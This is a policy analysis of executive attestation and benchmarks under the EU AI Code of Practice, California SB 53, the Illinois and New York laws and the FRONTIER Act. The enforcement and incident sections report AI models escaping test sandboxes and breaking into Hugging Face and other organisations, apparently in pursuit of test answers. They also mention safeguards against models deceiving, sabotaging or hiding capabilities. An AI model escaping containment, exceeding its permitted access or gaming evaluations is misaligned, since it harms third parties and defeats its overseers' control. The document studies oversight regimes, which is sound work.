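An officer can safely sign statements from the middle column if the records support them. For the right-hand column, the officer can attest that the company made a judgement and gave its reasons to the AI Office. For example, an officer could certify that the company judged the biological risk of version 3.1 acceptable on a given date, for the reasons in a particular section of the Model Report. This is much safer than certifying that the risk is acceptable, because the statement would be true even if the AI Office later found the reasons poor.

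"We adhere to the Code" covers both columns. The officer also can't rely on a narrow reading of the text, because signatories accept that it should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company that met every deadline with superficial tests would not be adhering to it. The statement has a more definite meaning than "we comply with the NIST framework", since a developer cannot choose which commitments apply, but proving it false would often require an argument about what was appropriate. The choice of the word "adhere" also matters. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes OpenAI's account of its practices. "Aligns" is reasonable in a headline, but in a certificate it could mean anything from full adherence to a general resemblance.

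### What signing gives a provider

The AI Act gives providers of advanced models three ways to show that they meet their duties. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers "may rely on codes of practice" until a harmonised standard is published. Compliance with a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. Providers that do neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Article 53(4) contains the same rule for the transparency and copyright duties.

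Signing the Code therefore has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard. The Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Adherence comes closest to evidence of care, the weakest of the four legal effects described earlier.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods of proving compliance would give them. In its accompanying guidelines, it also commits to focusing on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Providers that have not signed can expect more requests for information, and the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take into account a company's commitments made in a code of practice when it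 sets a fine.

The Act leaves unclear whether signing the Code removes the duty to show alternative means of compliance, because that duty applies to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, which reproduces the provision on codes, the Commission formally approves a code through an implementing act, a type of binding EU decision. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the Code adequate, but that is a separate step. The Commission seems to treat this finding as enough to exempt signatories. It requires xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, to show alternative means for the two chapters it did not sign, which implies that full signatories need not do so.

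A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would change the position, but one is unlikely to arrive soon because the European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies covers only high-risk systems.

The words "until a harmonised standard is published" suggest that providers can no longer rely on the Code once a suitable standard exists. If that standard covered only part of Article 55, such as cybersecurity, a sensible reading would let providers keep using the Code for the rest. Article 56 gives this reading some support, because it directs the AI Office to encourage the adaptation of codes "in light of emerging standards", which would be pointless if the first standard ended them. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, a certificate that relies on the Code should give its date and state that no harmonised standard yet covers the relevant duty.

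### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which had criticised the copyright chapter as overreach, signed only the safety chapter.

Companies that sign the code do not always stay on the European Commission's list of signatories. An earlier version of the list had 28 full signatories, but eight of them have since disappeared and one other company has joined. Several of the eight were little-known firms that may never have built a general-purpose model. Anyone who checks a certificate should look up the company on the current list and confirm which chapters it signed.

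Meta, the most prominent absentee, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site about constitutional law, had similarly argued that the third draft exceeded the Act's requirements and that the Commission would overstep its powers if it approved the text unamended. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories either. Non-signatories have the same legal duties as signatories if they offer their models in the EU, so their officers could still truthfully attest that their companies comply with the Act.

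### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). However, it has limited capacity to check what developers tell it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A signed statement could be particularly useful to a regulator of this size because it would give the company a reason to check its own claims first.

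The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so this reading is informed but unofficial. If it is right, the Code is becoming the benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

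Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The Code has measures on each of these subjects. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

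Companies that signed the Code still faced questions from the Commission. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had sought information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems escaped their control and carried out cyberattacks. An OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while one of Anthropic's models got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then volunteered some documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

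Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it has a research exemption and both models were being tested. But the Code applies throughout a model's life, including development before release. If the exemption applies, an officer who attests to following the Code is vouching for some work that the Act does not regulate. The officer's statement could then be false because the company breached the Code during testing, even if it had not breached the Act.

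### A gap between the Code and the Act

A complaint that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, made to the European Ombudsman in October 2025 raises the opposite possibility, that a company could follow the Code and still break the law. The Act requires providers to document the energy their models consume, including during development, but the Code has an exemption for missing data. Lagodinsky argues that this exemption violates the Act and makes the duty unenforceable, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*.

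The European Ombudsman opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026. The alleged conflict is between the Code and the Act itself, as the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* makes clear. Some descriptions of the case refer instead to discrepancies between the Code and the Commission's guidelines.

The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could assess only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend individual provisions to match the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain this view. If the Commission is right, its finding that the Code is adequate does not guarantee that every provision satisfies the Act. An officer could then correctly attest that the company followed the Code's transparency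 chapter, but wrongly conclude that it therefore met Article 53.

The Ombudsman also asked how the Commission decides whether to approve the Code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. Lagodinsky had suggested such approval to ensure uniform application. The Act does not explain the phrase or specify whether a code with general validity would bind companies that had not signed it. The EU has since reworded part of the paragraph containing this power, so a drafter should check the current text before relying on it.

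The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists the inquiry as ongoing. The Ombudsman can make recommendations but cannot change the Code or overrule the Commission. For now, an officer whose company uses the energy exemption should disclose it.

### The Illinois bill that would have borrowed the Code

Soon after the Code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it might shape expectations of frontier developers around the world. Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would give the Code a more direct effect in Illinois. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on 4 February 2026, and it will lapse if legislators do not pass it before their term ends in January 2027.

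As introduced, the bill would protect developers from liability for "critical harms". These must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. They must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would be protected if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before release.

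Under the bill, a developer that has written a substantially similar protocol also "shall be deemed to have complied" with these conditions if it accepts the EU's safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act as binding. The Code would thus have a much stronger effect in Illinois than in the EU. The AI Office can still find that a signatory broke the law, whereas a court in Illinois would have to treat the signatory as compliant.

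To use the shortcut, a developer must agree to be bound by the Code, but the bill does not require it to keep that agreement. Suppose a developer signs the Code and then releases a model without testing whether it could help build a biological weapon, and someone uses the model to kill 200 people. Under the ordinary route, the victims' families could defeat the developer's protection by showing that it had not followed its own protocol. Under the shortcut, the developer could answer that it had agreed to be bound by the Code.

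The families might still argue that skipping the test was reckless, but that argument might fail because the bill deems the developer to have complied with the subsection that contains the requirement not to act recklessly. The bill's official synopsis suggests that the shortcut replaces only the duties to publish. A court might well prefer that reading to one that protects reckless developers, but a drafter should settle the point in the bill rather than leave it to a court.

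The reference to Article 56 is also unclear. It most likely means the Code's safety chapter, but the Code is voluntary, and a court might doubt that it contains "requirements". Article 56 allows the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code exists, and those rules would fit the word "requirements" better. The bill does not name the Code or give a date, so it could adopt future European changes automatically, as the Texas Act does with changes to NIST's profile.

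Under the bill, a developer that relies on the Code would not have to certify anything. A developer can also qualify through an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models, but it must then certify to the state's Attorney General that the agreement meets the bill's conditions. A materially false or misleading certification would violate the Act.

These faults are fairly easy to fix. The bill could name the safety chapter of 10 July 2025, protect only developers that adhered to it, and exclude those that acted recklessly. It could also extend the certification to developers that rely on the Code. An officer would then have to attest to the company's conduct before the company could claim protection, and the Attorney General could check the facts in the Code's first ten commitments.

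## Company safety frameworks and licensed verifiers as alternative benchmarks

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that use developers' own frameworks as the benchmark, rather than any of the three documents. Under these laws, the developers of the most capable models write and publish frontier AI frameworks, which are their rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A developer must explain how it draws on recognised standards, and must then follow its framework. This gives regulators specific commitments to enforce, but a developer can make compliance easier by committing to less. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would keep the frameworks and also have licensed outside verifiers judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough.

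### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Each company's safety framework must cover subjects such as how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model from theft.

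The framework must also describe how the company approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 clearly count, and a company could cite the EU Code as evidence of industry practice. But the company only has to describe its approach, so it might well comply by stating that it had read ISO/IEC 42001 and decided not to use it.

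This is still an improvement on the final text of SB 1047, which required developers to consider outside guidance but not to publish their conclusions about it. Under SB 53, anyone can read a developer's framework and see which standards it left out. The standards it adopted become binding, because the law requires a developer to comply with its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to an assessment under NIST's Measure 2.6 before every release, skipping one breaks California law, even though NIST's document is voluntary. An officer should therefore check each mention of a standard before the framework is published, because "we follow the NIST framework" commits the company to something that nobody can define, while "our approach is informed by the NIST framework" commits it to very little.

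SB 53 gives outside documents a firmer effect for incident reporting only. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document is deemed to comply with California's reporting duty as long as it does so, and violates SB 53 if it falls short. The Illinois bill that would borrow the EU Code lacks this last provision.

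The rules on false statements come closest to an attestation requirement. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about its compliance with its framework. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation without that exception, so a developer that breaches its framework is still in violation even though an officer's honest but mistaken claim of compliance may be lawful. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply to the company, and no executive has to sign anything.

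New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's approach closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks and prohibits false statements. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires outside audits from 2028. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but does not require the developer to hire an auditor to check its compliance. Until the Illinois audits begin, regulators enforcing these laws will depend heavily on what developers publish about themselves and on employees and watchdogs who notice discrepancies.

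### A dispute over what a framework meant

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework, which serves as the company's frontier AI framework. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

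OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the safeguards, and did not claim to have applied them. It said they were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

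Even under OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

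The allegation raises a question of interpretation, whether the framework required the safeguards, and a question of fact, whether the model had long-range autonomy. An attestation can easily conflate them, since an officer who signed "we complied with our framework" would have been answering both. If a court later adopted the Midas Project's reading, the officer's statement would be false. It might still fall within SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but that exception would not excuse the missing safeguards.

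Ambiguity in a benchmark is a bigger problem when the company under assessment wrote the text. Someone unsure about a clause in ISO/IEC 42001 can at least compare how other companies and certifiers read it. The company is the main authority on what its own framework means, and it may not have to explain that meaning until it wants to release a model. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could adopt the same rule for frameworks. It could also require developers to publish their interpretation of a disputed clause before the release that depends on it. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model.

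An officer can reduce the risk without waiting for either reform by putting the interpretation in the statement. At a made-up developer facing the same question, the officer could sign this:

> "We released version 3.1 of our model on 2 November 2026 under the second edition of our frontier AI framework. We rated its cybersecurity risk as high. We did not apply the safeguards in section 4, because we read that section as covering only models that can also work independently for long periods. We judged from indirect tests that version 3.1 cannot, but we have no direct measure of this."

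A reader may disagree with the interpretation or the judgement, but the statement hides neither.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as adopting a voluntary safety plan of one's choice and being honest about it. This is a little unfair, since the law prescribes the subjects the plan must cover, but the developer does choose the level of safety. A company with a demanding framework also runs a greater risk of violating the law than one with a weak framework, so its lawyers have a reason to remove promises. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore weaken its commitments, though publishing the change exposes it to criticism.

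### An incident that California's reporting rules missed

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an incident the European Commission later asked about. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. The models apparently expected to find the test answers at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

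SB 53 reportedly did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the incident. KQED explains that the law's reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

The statute leaves slightly more room for argument than this account suggests. One kind of reportable incident requires no injury, only that a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This category excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion might not have applied. But a regulator would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, and breaking out of a test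 environment is not necessarily deception.

SB 53 also gave OpenAI duties beyond reporting. The law requires a developer's framework to address risks from internal use of its models, so a promise about how OpenAI contains models during tests could have been relevant to whether it complied. KQED's account covers only the reporting rule.

The incident shows that an attestation that "we reported every incident that the law requires" can mean very little. If KQED's reading is right, an OpenAI officer could truthfully have signed that statement in August, whether or not OpenAI had told anyone about Hugging Face. A more useful attestation would list every time a model got past the limits the company had set for it, and separately record which of those incidents the law required the company to report. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but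 does not think the work is finished. KQED also notes that reports under SB 53 go to the state, not the public, and that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often developers fail to disclose such incidents.

OpenAI asked California for stricter rules on 21 August, having lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. It wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking or accessing private data, and meet tougher security rules from the start of a model's development. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, who was suspicious of OpenAI's change of position. Kimura argued that the new rules could form a "moat" around established developers, because smaller rivals would struggle to afford the staff and technology. OpenAI had told Newsom a year earlier that large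 firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than new ones. Kimura still accepted that the protections might be necessary.

OpenAI's proposal would be a better benchmark than a general duty on each company to follow its own safety framework. An executive might attest, for example, that "We monitored every training run and evaluation of version 3.1 for attempts to break into other systems", and an auditor could check that statement against logs. It would also mean the same thing at every company if the law defined adequate monitoring.

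### Two kinds of outside review in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups the draft with a burst of other activity, including the passage of an Illinois frontier safety bill and a White House order on AI security. The introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still centres on the company framework, which large developers would have to write, publish and comply with, as in California.

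The federal wording on standards is a little stronger than California's. A framework must include information on how the developer "carries out" the incorporation of widely accepted national, international and industry practices, so a developer that had incorporated none would have nothing to describe. More importantly, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation within 180 days of the Act becoming law. The regulations could require developers to use parts of the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, or could adopt the EU Code's list of compulsory risks. Provisions that are now voluntary would then bind every large developer, even if its own framework promised little.

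The bill then creates two outside reviews, which ask different questions.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years |
| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation? |
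| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who signs | The lead auditor | The lead assessment partner or an equivalent official |

The Under Secretary licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) to carry out the second kind of review. To see why the bill has both kinds, suppose a developer's framework permits a model to raise the success rate on a biological weapons planning task by up to 25 percentage points, and the developer releases a model that raises it by 20. The compliance auditor should conclude that the developer followed this part of its framework. The IVO can ask whether 25 points was a sensible limit and recommend a lower one.

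The audit report must describe any material deviations from the framework and the reasons for them. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior staff to implement the framework and given them enough power to do so. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor rather than the company would have to decide which reading of the framework was right, and then whether the company had deviated from it. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

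The bill does not define "substantially complied", the same gap as in the Texas law. A reader should therefore look at the list of deviations before the overall conclusion.

### What "acceptable" means

The IVO's benchmark is the most ambitious in any of the frontier AI laws and bills discussed so far, because it covers the model's risk as well as the developer's conduct. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the benchmark as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have materially contributed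 to the incident by helping with a weapon, acting criminally without human oversight, or evading control.

In its simplest form, the test is whether

*B* > *p* × *L*,

where *B* is the expected benefit of the model over some period, *p* is the probability that it contributes to a catastrophe in that period, and *L* is the loss if it does. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $10 billion a year, and the only serious danger is an attack that would kill 100,000 people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, *L* is $1 trillion, and the model passes as long as the yearly probability of the attack is below 1 per cent.

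Nobody can currently measure such a probability very precisely. One IVO might estimate it at 0.3 per cent, an expected loss of $3 billion, and pass the model, while another with the same test results might estimate 3 per cent, or $30 billion, and fail it. They could also disagree about the benefits, since the bill does not specify whether to count the developer's profits, or whether to exclude benefits that people could have got from a rival's safer model. If the second IVO accepted a forecast of $40 billion a year in benefits, it would pass the model too. The benchmark therefore does poorly on the SEC's test of consistent measurement, even though it addresses the question that regulators most want answered.

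The definition has another weakness that better measurement would not fix. Suppose a $50 million filter would cut the probability from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent. It would reduce the expected loss by $2 billion a year, so a careful company would buy it, and a court applying negligence law would probably ask why the developer had not. But on a literal reading the model passes without the filter, because its $10 billion benefit already exceeds the $3 billion expected loss. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable risk it can carry and still be acceptable. A drafter could fix this by also requiring every safeguard whose benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

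Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable in principle. The FDA does it when it decides whether to approve a drug, and it would be hard to justify allowing any powerful model under a rule that ignored benefits. But the FDA usually has clinical trials that measure both in the same patients, whereas an IVO would be comparing a commercial forecast with the estimated probability of something that has never happened.

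The bill leaves much of the method to the IVOs. Each licence applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. The regulations must also set minimum requirements for assessments that take account of relevant frameworks and best practices, which could include recognised standards. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, welcomes a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition might improve the methods, but a developer chooses its own IVO and could look for one with generous assumptions. Strict minimum requirements would limit this. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, would also report every year on the market and on the IVOs' independence from the industry.

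### What the two outsiders certify

The lead auditor signs the compliance report "certifying the results of the audit". The bill does not explain this phrase, but it most naturally means that the auditor vouches for the report's findings, including the finding on substantial compliance. The auditor does not certify the quality of the framework itself.

The bill is more specific about the IVO. Its responsible official must certify four things:

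- the report is accurate and omits no material information;
- the IVO was qualified to carry out the assessment;
- the IVO has no conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them;
- the assessment complied with the regulations.

The official vouches for a report that assesses in detail whether the model's risk is acceptable, but none of these is a direct statement that it is. The certification that the report is accurate also has no qualifier like "based on my knowledge", so an honest mistake could make it false. The bill prohibits an IVO only from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission, so a false certification would not always be a violation.

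The official comes closer to vouching for safety in a second document. Within 14 days of receiving a report, the developer must tell the IVO how it has responded or will respond to any recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to send a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate to ensure acceptable levels of mitigation. The developer must pass this opinion on to the Under Secretary. The bill calls the opinion a "professional judgment", so proving it dishonest would normally mean showing that the official did not believe it or had no proper basis for it.

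The bill does not explicitly require the IVO to conclude that a developer has passed or failed, but it implies that there will be such a finding, because an IVO must issue a supplementary report within seven days if it determines that an earlier finding of acceptable mitigation is no longer valid. The bill also requires the IVO to identify any "material weakness", a term from financial reporting. Under the SEC's rules, management cannot call its controls effective if they have even one material weakness. The bill has no equivalent rule, so an IVO could list three material weaknesses and still describe the overall position as acceptable. Adopting the SEC's rule would close this gap.

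The duty to issue supplementary reports is a strength that most of the other benchmarks lack. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can stay valid through several model releases, but an IVO would have to withdraw its conclusion if new capabilities made that conclusion untrue. A reader who found no supplementary report could therefore place more trust in the IVO's last assessment.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models the IVO verified have failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to carry out. This should make IVOs cautious, perhaps to the point of recommending every correction they can think of. Yet the bill gives them almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, not for property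 loss, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. An IVO that met its obligations and followed all applicable regulations and guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

The immunity probably reflects a worry that no firm would sign an opinion about catastrophic risk if one mistake could bankrupt it. The lead auditor, who signs a narrower and less risky statement, gets no immunity.

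### No signature from the company

The bill requires developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, file a disclosure statement, and send the Under Secretary a report on each IVO assessment, but it does not require executives or anyone else at the company to certify anything. The disclosure statement must name three points of contact, the first of whom only has to receive inquiries.

The company would still be liable for much of what it states. A developer that violates the transparency rules, including the duty to comply with its own framework, would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The same maximum applies to a material misrepresentation or omission in the report that the developer sends after an IVO's assessment. The bill's general ban on false statements is narrower than the one in California's SB 53. It covers only the transparency report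 that a developer publishes with each new model, and only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. A false claim in a press release that the company had followed its framework could violate SB 53 but not this clause.

Executives could face criminal penalties even though the bill would not require them to sign a statement that a model is safe enough to run. Under an existing federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can be imprisoned for up to five years. This could apply to an executive who sent the Under Secretary a report they knew to be false. The bill would also make it a crime to wilfully violate, or wilfully direct someone else to violate, an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce suspending or restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Offenders could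 face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

Sarbanes-Oxley requires signatures from both executives and auditors, because Congress wanted managers to examine their own controls before an auditor did. The FRONTIER Act requires signatures only from the outside verifiers. Its sponsors could fairly easily require an executive to certify the post-assessment report, which already has to contain the framework, a summary of the IVO's concerns and its opinion on the company's response. The executive could certify that the summary is fair, that the company gave the IVO everything it asked for, and that the company has taken the corrective actions it describes. An executive can know all of this without having to judge whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk.

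Such a certificate would matter more because the bill does not clearly require a developer to follow its IVO's recommendations. The developer must describe the actions it has taken or intends to take, but the bill sets no penalty for taking none. The regulations could, however, make some corrections compulsory. An executive who had to sign a statement that the company had decided not to make a recommended correction would probably want to know why.

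### Whether states could still require an attestation

If the FRONTIER Act became law in its July form, states might be unable to require executives to sign safety statements. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The auditing category explicitly includes attestation, but only by someone other than the developer. An executive's attestation would more likely fall under transparency, which includes any disclosure to a state about a developer's practices for managing catastrophic risk.

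Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The text is less clear, because "new" could mean obligations that states adopt after the federal law, or any that go beyond it. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so an officer who lied about safety could presumably still face an ordinary fraud claim.

This clause has attracted much of the criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the loss of state safeguards and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. A forum analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, differs slightly, saying that employees could report a safety incident through a confidential channel open to the public but would have no protection against losing their jobs afterwards. The earlier discussion draft included whistleblower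 protections. Their absence would weaken any attestation regime, because outsiders will rarely discover a false certificate unless an employee reveals it.

Other safety advocates are more positive. In reactions published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the "strong auditing provisions" and noted that the bill would displace less state law than the draft. Purser still wanted more changes.

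### Where the bill stands

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

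Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to KQED, a week before the bill was introduced. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, then pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The July text would already have gone further than SB 53 on this point. It lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. It does not define loss of control, but it would be hard to argue that the term excludes a model that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company.

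Targeted News Service reported that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text to follow. The certification clauses may change, so anyone who relies on them should check the new text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. SB 53 will continue to bind the developers it covers until a federal law passes, and New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027.

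## Whether conformity shows that a system is safe

ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and much of the EU Code set out how developers should manage risk, but not how safe a model has to be. Critics object that an officer who attests to conformity is vouching for the wrong thing, because a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

Defenders reply that executives can know and control the process. They can find out whether staff tested a model and who approved its release, but not whether a stranger will misuse it next year. Holding executives responsible for results they could not foresee would also discourage careful people from signing.

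This is right about the future, but a test result is a fact about the past, and an executive can know it as easily as the minutes of a meeting. Executives also control the decision to release a model, so they could attest that it stayed within a fixed limit on a specified test without promising anything about what happens later. The reply also assumes that companies with good processes tend to have safer products. Researchers have tested that assumption on older standards, with mixed results.

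### Two developers and 300 attempts

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each try 300 times to get their own model to give forbidden help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Alder's model never gives it, while Birch's gives it in 30 of the attempts, or 10 per cent.

Alder's result does not mean that its model never fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

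*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so a true rate of up to about 1 per cent remains possible at 95 per cent confidence. Birch's true rate is probably between 7 and 14 per cent.

Both officers can truthfully sign the statement "we measured and documented the risk of misuse". Both companies could also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and neither the NIST framework nor the EU Code sets a limit below 10 per cent.

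An acceptance threshold would supply the figure. Suppose a law allowed a release only if tests showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. Alder would only just pass, because with a single failure it would have needed at least 473 attempts. Birch would fail, and its officer could not truthfully sign that the model met the limit. Nobody would have to argue about whether Birch's safeguards were "appropriate".

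Choosing a limit on how often the model may fail is hard. The table below shows how many attempts, all without a failure, a developer would need to meet different limits. The last column gives the chance that a user who tries 100 times gets the forbidden help at least once, if the model fails exactly as often as the limit allows.

| Limit on the failure rate | Attempts needed with no failures | Chance of success within 100 tries |
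|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1% |

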